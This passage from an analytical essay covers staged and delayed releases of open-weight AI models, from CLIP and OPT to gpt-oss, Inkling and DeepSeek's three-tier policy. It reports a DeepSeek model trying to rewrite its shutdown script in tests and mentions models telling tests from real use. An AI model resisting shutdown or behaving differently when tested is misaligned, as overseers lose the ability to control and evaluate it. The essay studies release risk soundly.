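The prefixes RN and ViT stand for two designs of image model. The ViT versions cut each picture into square patches, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. ViT-B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32 but divides the same picture into four times as many patches, so it works from finer detail. The final version has about as many parameters as ViT-L/14 but takes larger pictures. OpenAI found it the best of all the versions, although RN50x64 has more parameters. CLIP therefore became more capable in steps, even when its parameter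 count did not rise.

OpenAI's original research report, from early 2021, already covered the best version, so the training schedule cannot explain why the company held that version back for over a year. The whole release took about 15 months, compared with nearly nine for GPT-2.

OpenAI's reason for releasing CLIP's weights in steps is less clear. The *Model Card* for ViT-L/14, in the modified copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does not explain the intervals or mention a staged release, but it does describe risks that could justify caution. OpenAI intended CLIP for researchers and advised against deploying it in any product. It ruled out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performed, because there were no established ways to test such systems for fairness.

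OpenAI had also tested CLIP on FairFace, a dataset of labelled face photographs. The model identified gender with more than 96% accuracy in every racial group, race with about 93% accuracy and age with about 63%. When the researchers added crime-related and animal categories, CLIP put people into them at significantly different rates depending on race and gender. These differences changed with the choice of categories, so a good result with one set of categories would not guarantee a good result with another.

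This is useful evidence about risk, but OpenAI described it in the original CLIP paper and seems to have published nothing about how people used the smaller versions during the pauses between releases. OpenAI also set no public condition for releasing the larger versions. CLIP's MIT licence allows almost any use, so the warnings about surveillance were only advice.

Meanwhile, other developers began reproducing CLIP, as they had with GPT-2. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets and models, later published what The Decoder called the best open-source CLIP model at the time.

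### Wider access to the same model

In August 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to the image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights afterwards. Solaiman calls this an initial attempt at a staged release. Here the steps differed in how much people could do with the model, not in how capable it was.

Starting with hosted access is a sensible way to learn what people want from a model, although they may save their worst requests until they have the weights. But Stability AI had only 12 days before the weights leaked. After that, it could still have cancelled the official release if it had found a serious problem, but 4chan users would have kept their copies. Solaiman concludes that a developer releasing a model this way needs to prevent leaks and build in safety measures from the start.

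Meta set access by model size when it published its OPT language models in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes nine sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest. Meta accepted applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories, and allowed only non-commercial use.

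The paper describes no pause between releasing the different sizes. Zhang and colleagues did not promise to open the largest model to everyone later, or say what they would need to learn first. They wanted researchers to measure its limitations before companies deployed such models widely. They also wanted to spare other groups the cost and pollution of training their own. They estimated that training the largest OPT model produced 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3. Including trial runs and interruptions roughly doubled the OPT figure.

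Zhang and colleagues published their risk tests together with the models. In one, the largest model continued each of 10,000 openings 25 times and produced toxic language more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. In another, it showed more stereotypical bias than GPT-3 in most categories. On a test of conversation safety, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.567 on unsafe topics, compared with 0.250 for BlenderBot 1, an earlier chatbot that Meta had trained on selected conversations.

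Zhang and colleagues knew of ways to reduce such problems but did not apply them, because they were trying to reproduce GPT-3. They thought the technology was not ready for commercial use. The tables on bias and toxicity give results only for the 175-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the freely available 66-billion-parameter model was safer, or by how much. The smaller model was 44 times the size of the GPT-2 version that OpenAI had withheld in 2019.

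The application process was not a reliable barrier either. Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass weights on, although having to apply deters some people. In July 2022, about ten weeks after OPT, the BigScience research community gave the public an alternative by releasing BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download.

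### Meta's Llama models

Meta came closer to delaying a model for safety with Llama 2. On 18 July 2023, it published versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back one with 34 billion. It said it had not had time for enough red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

Meta delayed this model for safety, but the delay could not work as a stage because anyone could download the more capable 70-billion-parameter version on the first day. Meta was also waiting to finish its own tests of the delayed model, not to learn from how people used the published versions.

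Meta never published the general 34-billion-parameter model, but in August it released a programming model built from it as part of Code Llama. Meta may have found something worrying in the general version, or it may have lost interest once it had two smaller models and a larger one. Nobody outside the company knows which, so the missing model is weak evidence that a test result stopped a release.

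From the outside, Llama 3's release looks more like GPT-2's. Meta released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 18 April 2024, and one with 405 billion on 23 July as part of Llama 3.1. The 96-day gap is within the range of gaps between GPT-2's releases, and the July model was nearly six times as large as the larger April model.

The resemblance is mostly a coincidence, because Meta was still training the largest model in April. It published the smaller ones when they were ready and did not present their release as a trial. Before releasing the 405-billion-parameter model in July, Meta tested whether it would help people plan chemical or biological attacks or hack computers, and found no significant benefit over having the internet alone. Those tests could have given Meta a reason to withhold the model, but it could have run them without releasing the smaller ones.

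Treating each generation of models as a stage stretches the idea of staged release too far, I think, because a developer that publishes each model as soon as it is ready has not delayed anything to learn from the last one. It would also mean that a great many developers practise staged release. Still, the Llama generations share some features with one. Llama 3 appeared exactly nine months after Llama 2, about as long as the entire GPT-2 release took, so Meta had time to see how people used the older models. Each generation was more capable, and nothing forced Meta to publish the next one.

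### Delays without a smaller first step

OpenAI returned to open-weight language models in 2025 with gpt-oss. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that the company had released no open model since GPT-2. This is true of language models, but OpenAI had also released CLIP in that period.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for a second time in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model the following week but needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and he did not know how long this would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, added that this model "can't be deprecated", or retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*,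 2025).

The same problem had led OpenAI to publish GPT-2 in steps, but with gpt-oss it released nothing until it had finished testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced both sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach the High risk level in its safety policy.

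For some questions, this method is better than watching how the public uses the model. It does not depend on a criminal making a mistake, and it gives a result before the weights are released. It also accounts for the effects of fine-tuning, which a test of the ordinary model would miss. But OpenAI could test only for dangers it had thought of, and much of the misuse of GPT-3 had surprised it.

OpenAI had two sizes ready, but publishing the smaller one first and observing it for three weeks would have revealed little about slow kinds of misuse. If the median time from release to discovery is a year, the exponential model used earlier for GPT-2 implies that only about 4% of cases would have been discovered in that time. The extra tests were probably a better use of the three weeks.

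Z.ai also delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 without first giving the public a weaker version to try. Simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues showed that the model's safeguards were still weak after the delay.

### How the releases compare

The table applies the criteria to each release, with GPT-2 for comparison. "None known" means the developer does not appear to have published any such evidence, though it may have collected some privately.

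| Release | Steps and dates | Reason for the interval | Evidence published | More capable at each step? | Evidence gathered between steps? | Could it have stopped the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion, February to November 2019 | To assess the effects of each version | Reader surveys, detection tests, misuse monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI |
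| CLIP | 102 million to 623 million, January 2021 to April 2022 | Unclear | Bias tests in the original paper | Yes | None known | No public condition |
| OPT | Up to 66 billion open, 175 billion on request, May 2022 | No interval | Bias and toxicity tests | Yes, for approved researchers | No | No |
| Stable Diffusion | Hosted access, then weights, August 2022 | To begin with hosted access | None known from the hosted period | No, same model | Unclear | No, the weights leaked |
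| Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion, July 2023; 34 billion held back | Unfinished safety testing | Safety tests | No, the largest came out first | Unclear | Possibly |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion, April 2024; 405 billion, July 2024 | Unfinished training | Tests of help with weapons and hacking | Yes | Yes, on the largest model | Possibly, but no public condition |
| gpt-oss | 20 and 120 billion, 5 August 2025 | Extra safety tests | Tests after harmful fine-tuning | No, both at once | Yes, before any release | Probably |
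| GLM-5.3 | Announced 14 August 2026, weights 28 August | Unexpected hacking ability | None known | No, same model | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the later releases clearly meets all three criteria. CLIP comes closest in form, since OpenAI had the better versions ready and published them gradually. But the decision to release gpt-oss was more closely tied to evidence, because OpenAI postponed it without setting a new date while testing continued. Neither release combined a gradual increase in capability with a public promise to stop if something went wrong.

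The reasons also differ. Developers cited safety for delaying gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 and the missing Llama 2 model. The gap between Llama 3 releases came from the training schedule, and Meta restricted OPT partly to support research without encouraging commercial use. Marketing could have influenced any of these releases, since several launches attract more attention than one and different sizes suit different computers, but there is no good evidence that it set the dates.

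### Misuse of the earlier versions

None of these developers seems to have published a study of how people misused one version before releasing the next. This is a pity for CLIP, which had the longest period of observation. By April 2022, its first versions had been public for about 65 weeks. Assuming a median of one year from release to discovery, people would have found nearly 60% of the discoverable misuse of those versions, but only about 16% for ViT-L/14, which had been public for three months.

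Surveillance uses of CLIP would have been particularly hard to find. A company that used it to search camera footage would have had no reason to say so, and the people filmed would not have known which model the company used. Even a careful search of public forums would probably have missed most such systems.

CLIP's effect on image generators was easier to see. During 2021, hobbyists used the public versions of CLIP to steer other programs toward pictures that matched a caption. Stable Diffusion then used the text-reading half of ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had released in January 2022, to interpret people's requests. That August, people on 4chan used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of celebrities. Testing how well CLIP recognised faces would not have revealed this danger, though someone following the hobbyists might have guessed at it.

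Withholding ViT-L/14 would probably not have prevented the abuse for long, because Stability AI used LAION's version of CLIP instead of OpenAI's in Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022.

Stable Diffusion is also the only candidate known to have been misused between its first step and its official release, when 4chan users made those images with the leaked weights. Stability AI may not have known in time to withhold the official copy. Even if it had, withholding it would have stopped only people unwilling to use the leaked one.

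## Why developers stopped releasing weights this way

When OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 in November 2019, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it hoped its example would be "useful to developers of future powerful models". Seven months later it launched GPT-3 without publishing any weights. Other large companies were also becoming less open. Solaiman compared how developers first released their language models between 2018 and 2022 and found that models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly fairly open, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed.

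Closed developers such as OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best language models private, so they had none to release in stages. Open-weight developers such as Meta and Z.ai continued to publish weights but rarely released a small version first and waited before releasing larger ones. The two groups had different reasons for not staging releases. OpenAI had given up staged release by June 2020, so later developments can't explain its decision, though they might explain why the practice never came back.

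### Hosted access to GPT-3

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a connection through which other companies could build hosted access to GPT-3 into their own programs. It gave three reasons for not publishing the weights:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights.
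- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, which mattered because it found future uses hard to predict.

The cost of running the models is the least convincing of these reasons. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the smallest was about the size of the GPT-2 version that people had been running at home since February 2019. OpenAI could have released the GPT-3 models in order of size, starting with the smallest, as it had with GPT-2.

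Limiting misuse is a better reason to host a model instead of releasing its weights. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before it could go live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It promised to cut off anyone using GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or faked grass-roots campaigns. Hosting also gave OpenAI some chance of noticing state-backed groups, which it was very unlikely to find through its forum searches in 2019. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

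OpenAI still released GPT-3 gradually, but by adding users instead of publishing larger models. OpenAI explained in 2022 that it started with a private trial and ended the waiting list only after it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. If a wider trial had gone badly, the company could have narrowed it again. Limited early access to hosted models became common again in 2026. For example, the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to customers whom officials would approve one by one (Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). This differs from staged release of weights because the developer can still monitor users and withdraw the model.

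Since income and safety both favoured hosting, OpenAI's statements can't show which mattered more. Income was certainly a factor. OpenAI listed it first, and by September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of applications for the service and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). Free weights would have undercut both the service and the licence. OpenAI later published the weights of CLIP and of Whisper, which transcribes speech, but kept those of its flagship language models. That is consistent with protecting its main product or with being most worried about its most capable models.

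Income from hosting explains Google's behaviour less well. Solaiman lists Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed, so outsiders could not use them even through a server. Their developers gave up the benefits of publication without gaining any subscribers. They may have been protecting future products or may have feared a scandal over what the models produced.

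### From watching for misuse to testing for it

In 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly because it had seen no significant misuse of the smaller versions. By 2024 it was recommending that developers base such decisions on testing instead. It told the US government that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build a model should test it for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. Developers who did plan to publish them should also test versions altered as an attacker might alter them. OpenAI would have exempted much cheaper models, because they seemed unlikely to pose such risks and the tests could use up a large part of a small developer's budget.

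*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The researchers played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it could still do as well on general tests.

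Next they trained the model in the two areas that worried them, biology and hacking. For biology, they let it search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its High risk level. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, the altered model averaged three to five points more than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access. The real difference was probably smaller, because Wallace and colleagues did not give rival models the same hostile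 training. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models, and they say the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reduces the release decision to whether an attacker could raise the model to the High capability level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. Having these answers before release matters most when the possible harm is a biological attack, because the developer cannot wait for a few cases before deciding, as it could with spam.

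Tests can still miss dangers that nobody thought of, as OpenAI found with its model for long-running tasks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may be misleading. This is a bigger problem for developers that publish weights, because they have to rely on tests more than companies that host their models do.

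Many open-weight developers also adopted neither practice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that the French developer Mistral had published rules for moderating what users type but no tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, reports that developers of popular open-weight video generators rarely describe the risk or any measures against it. Better tests can't be the reason these developers don't release in stages.

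Tests of hostile fine-tuning explain why a careful developer today might prefer three weeks of laboratory testing to three months of monitoring forums. They cannot explain OpenAI's choice in 2020, because the company developed its tests later.

### Competition among open-weight developers

A developer that gives away its weights needs to benefit in some other way. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI says the usual benefits are brand, recruitment and a community of outside programmers who build on and improve the company's technology. All of these depend on people choosing the model. If a rival publishes something better during an 11-week pause, programmers may build on that and never switch back.

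The risk has grown since GPT-2. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open-weight models and their developers have both grown in number faster than their closed equivalents since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Suppose a developer is nine months behind and, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, spreads its release over nine months. If closed models keep improving at the same pace, its best model will be 18 months behind by the time the public can download it.

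A shortage of computing power can also lead a developer to release weights sooner. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because its machines could not keep up with demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run the model for the customers Moonshot was turning away. A company in that position would lose users it had already attracted if it waited several months to release the weights.

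Developers still delay some releases despite competition. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, while Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K2, was drawing attention. OpenAI cited safety testing, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* reported rumours of a technical fault. Z.ai also cited safety when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving that reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). He is not entirely detached, since Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

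These delays lasted weeks, and each developer then released the model it had intended to release. Competition seems to discourage long pauses without preventing short ones. This is mostly inferred from how developers behave, since none appears to have said publicly that it skipped a staged release because of its rivals. This explanation also has little bearing on OpenAI in June 2020, when nobody offered a free model comparable to GPT-3.

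### EleutherAI's case for publishing at once

Some developers thought holding weights back was wrong in principle. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that independent researchers founded the collective in 2020 because OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 stifled research into the capabilities, failures and biases of such models. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had kept his own replica of GPT-2 private the year before.

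EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some safety research, such as working out what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and that some abilities appear only in large models. EleutherAI thought models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to study because GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe. It also thought researchers should study them before more dangerous models arrived.

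EleutherAI also thought secrecy came too late. It believed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how well simply making a model larger worked. Any well-funded group could then build a similar model. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and withholding a model was least likely to stop them. Like Hugh Zhang in 2019, it compared language models to Photoshop and argued that society had to learn to live with fakes.

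The argument that open weights help research is strong. OpenAI had a programme for academics, but it admitted very few at first and had tens of thousands of applicants. Leahy said that opening such models would help researchers with few resources, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs" (VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*). A developer could meet some of this need by lending weights to approved researchers, as the Grover team had done, but someone has to check the applications, and researchers with the fewest connections are likely to wait longest.

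The safety argument has more gaps. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, but OpenAI was controlling access to it, so its record is weak evidence of what people would do with the weights. EleutherAI offered no data for its two 99% figures. People later used its own GPT-J to run the bot on 4chan and, reportedly, the criminal writing service WormGPT, and neither required a government's resources.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates these groups by how quickly they find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. If a group's members find one at a yearly rate *λ*, the share still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*), and an immediate release would give that share access. Commey uses example rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders.

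| Group | Without a substitute after 11 weeks | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers (*λ* = 0.95) | 82% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders (*λ* = 0.70) | 86% | 50% |
| Attackers with no other route (*λ* = 0) | 100% | 100% |

After a year, withholding the weights would be holding back more defenders than sophisticated attackers, as EleutherAI feared, but also all the attackers who had no other way to get such a model. Over 11 weeks, it would delay most people in every group. Commey assumed, rather than measured, the rates at which people would get a similar model elsewhere. Those rates would have been far too low for the last stage of GPT-2, because students published a similar model within nine days of the stage's start. Depending on the assumptions, any of the four release policies Commey compared could come out best, including immediate release and giving defenders a head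 start.

EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Its case for publishing at once therefore applied to models of a kind that already existed. Biderman recalled that over two years it published three models, each the largest open-source language model in the world at the time. Each model was larger than the last, but EleutherAI wasn't holding back a finished model to see how people used the previous one.

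### The reaction to GPT-2

The criticism in 2019 may have discouraged other developers from releasing weights in stages. A company that announced a staged release risked being accused of a publicity stunt, and ridiculed further if nothing bad happened. Outsiders would find this motive hard to detect, because few companies would admit to choosing a release policy to avoid embarrassment.

Still, no developer is known to have cited the reaction as a reason for stopping. OpenAI came closest in 2025, when it discussed whether its caution over GPT-2 had been necessary, but not how people had received it. In 2024, it had told the US government that the staged release was an experiment that gave it the confidence to publish the full model. Miles Brundage also defended the release, with no sign of embarrassment.

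Developers have also continued to announce delays for safety reasons, and some have been praised for it. OpenAI cited safety when it postponed gpt-oss, but it would have had good reason to give a different reason if the memory of GPT-2 were a strong deterrent.

### Small models made from large ones

OpenAI trained the four sizes of GPT-2 on the same text in much the same way, so it could reasonably expect the larger ones to be more capable and riskier. That assumption is less safe now because developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. This can make the small model much more capable than its size suggests. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published R1 together with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers.

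A smaller model trained to find security flaws could be more useful to a hacker than a larger one without that training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this task by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Özcan and colleagues say size is no longer a perfect measure of ability or risk, but they still consider it a rough guide when the differences are large. Some of the ten most downloaded text generators in 2025 were about 400 times the size of others.

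This makes it harder to choose the order of a staged release, but a developer can test its models and release the weakest first, whatever their sizes. Distillation even makes one part of staging easier, because the large model has to exist before anyone can train a small one on its output. The developer therefore has a finished model to hold back, as OpenAI did in 2019.

### Which explanations hold up

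Hosted access is by far the best-supported explanation for why OpenAI stopped releasing weights in stages. The company gave its reasons at the time, and the change came within months of the last GPT-2 release. Hosting a model also let the company detect and stop misuse, which solved the problem that had led it to release GPT-2 in stages. This is enough to explain the decision, although the 2019 criticism may have made it easier.

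There is less evidence about open-weight developers because most have never explained why they publish everything at once. Competition for users best fits the conduct of companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Principle better explains EleutherAI's choice, since it had no product to sell and said plainly why it objected to delay. Testing before release gave cautious companies an alternative to staged release, but developers tested too unevenly for this to explain the whole group's behavior.

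Safety guidance still includes staged release. Tse and colleagues list it among the options for models of intermediate risk, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* recommends trials with limited access before a developer publishes weights. No developer appears to have said that it stopped because the pauses between stages taught it too little, although the results from GPT-2 would have been a good reason to stop.

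## Rules for deciding whether the next stage may go ahead

At the end of each pause, a developer has to decide whether to publish the next version. With a clear rule, outsiders would know what evidence the developer will consider, who will judge it and what result would stop the release. OpenAI had only part of such a rule in 2019. Two open-weight developers, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, published fuller ones in 2026, and the European Union encourages developers of the most powerful models to write their own.

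### What could have stopped GPT-2

In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 in a few months unless a partner's finding or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Release was therefore the default, and the less OpenAI's partners and staff could detect, the more likely it was to go ahead. If one person was misusing the 774-million version in a way that had a one-in-seven chance of coming to light during the last pause, as estimated earlier for slow harms, there was a six-in-seven chance that OpenAI would go ahead without knowing.

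If OpenAI had instead promised to hold the model back until someone showed it was safe, poor monitoring would have prolonged the delay, perhaps forever, because nobody can prove that a model will never be misused.

OpenAI gave no threshold in its August or November announcements. It did not say whether one spam campaign would be enough to stop the release, or how much more convincing the full model could be than the previous version. Of the five findings it listed in November, those on extremist fine-tuning, detection and bias were reasons for caution, while the lack of strong evidence of misuse and the small rise in credibility favoured release. OpenAI did not explain how it had weighed these findings against each other.

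In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", yet it released a larger model the same day. It released another version when the evidence had made it less cautious. Both decisions may have been right, but an outsider can't tell from them what evidence would have led OpenAI to decide differently.

### How small steps add up

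The full model scored 0.19 points out of ten higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version, a gain OpenAI considered low. Its gain over the 355-million version, the largest one public until August, was 0.84 points. Most of that gain came with the 774-million version, but Cornell ran the survey in October, too late to affect that version's release.

A developer can always pass a test like this by taking smaller steps. If OpenAI had spread the same 0.84 points evenly over five versions, each would have gained about 0.17, less than the gain it considered low. Imprecise measurements make this worse. The Cornell survey had a margin of error of about 0.4 points on the difference between two versions, so ten successive gains of 0.19 could each have looked like no change while adding up to 1.9 points.

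OpenAI may still have been right to judge the last step on its own. By November anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version, so OpenAI could control only the additional harm from releasing the full model. And if the benefit of every step exceeds the harm it adds, the total benefit exceeds the total harm, however many steps there are.

The reasoning fails when a developer approves a step because its harm is small, without asking whether its benefit is even smaller. If five versions each add two units of harm and one of benefit, the harm of each may look negligible, but together they cause ten units of harm for five of benefit. OpenAI's November reasoning was open to this error because it mentioned a benefit, that the full model would help people detect GPT-2's output, but did not compare it with the harm.

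The error would have mattered little for GPT-2, since OpenAI had only three such decisions to make and nobody has documented serious harm from any version. It matters more when many developers release a long series of models, and each developer compares its model with the last one somebody else published.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how it decided to release them and how it intends to decide about stronger models. The company considers whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

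The company tests what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get it to do them, and what happens once someone removes its safeguards. The decision also depends on whether organisations have patched their systems or can catch an attack in progress, and whether defenders have good tools. A model that is too risky to publish this year might therefore become acceptable later, even if it hasn't changed.

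The company proposes several intermediate steps, each with a purpose:

- Defenders get early hosted access, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same help. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws, by first giving it to a small group of trusted organisations.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build tools that detect or block attacks.
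- Vetted safety researchers get what engineers call white-box access, which lets them study the model's internal workings.
- The public gets monitored hosted access, so that the developer can see how people try to misuse the model while it still has some control.

Publishing the weights may follow, but Thinking Machines says it does not have to. The company wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

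The main advantage of these steps over GPT-2's stages is that a developer can undo most of them, because it keeps the weights on its own servers even when it lets people fine-tune the model. The developer also learns about the same model it is thinking of releasing, whereas OpenAI had to judge a larger GPT-2 partly from how people used a smaller one. But seeing little misuse while the model is hosted is only partly reassuring, because people may wait for the weights before trying the most harmful uses.

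Hosted fine-tuning is the least familiar of these steps. It lets users train the model with their own data and methods, which Thinking Machines says gives them most of the benefits of open weights. The company acknowledges that this also allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access. It has an interest here because it offers hosted fine-tuning through its service, Tinker. It also recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each widening of access lets in more people who might misuse them. The steps can't take too long either, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

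### How Inkling passed

Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which is known as marginal risk. Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. They also tested the models with requests for harmful content in 17 languages, using text, images and audio, and with harmless requests that looked similar.

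Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to get help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Those that compared safeguards did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

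The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The altered versions remained comparable to other open-weight models on the weapons and hacking tests. Thinking Machines did not treat this as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. It concluded that neither model meaningfully did so.

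This is a more thorough case for release than OpenAI made in 2019, and publishing Inkling was probably reasonable. But the company's question about readiness added little to the case. The company answered that defenders were already dealing with models at least as strong, which shows that Inkling would not make their job much harder, but not that they were coping. Inkling would have passed even if the existing models had already overwhelmed them.

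We also can't learn much from Inkling about how the intermediate steps would work. Thinking Machines describes early access for testers, but it doesn't describe a period of watching the public use a hosted Inkling before deciding whether to release the weights. That makes sense for a model that added little risk, but the company hasn't yet shown what it would do with one that added a lot.

Thinking Machines says it has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next step, how to treat uncertainty, what should cause a pause or how to measure readiness. It plans to publish stop conditions later. Its default is stricter than OpenAI's was in 2019, because access widens only if the evidence supports it. How much stricter it is in practice depends on what counts as support. If it is enough that testers find nothing, a weak test will let a model through, just as weak monitoring could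 have done then.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used to say that it published the weights of all its models. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a policy on when it would withhold them.

DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosted access and the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is because some of a hosted model's safeguards are filters running on DeepSeek's servers, and people who download the weights don't get them. DeepSeek will therefore test the model again without these filters before publishing its weights.

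In an outside evaluation the previous week, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and in 12% with them. A developer that tested only the hosted version, which has the filters, would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than three.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest downloadable model and the leading hosted models. The result puts the candidate in one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

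| Tier | Level in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

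A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek has decided in advance not to reach. For L2 models, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release, such as changes to the model's training. Before approval, it must also "consider" releasing the model in stages, but it could still decide to publish everything at once.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

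### One model in three tiers

To illustrate the tiers, suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called X and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning a greater ability or tendency to cause harm. DeepSeek has not published such a scale, and the figures are invented.

| Risk area | Model X | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
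| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 78 | 70 | 76 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 60 | L1 |

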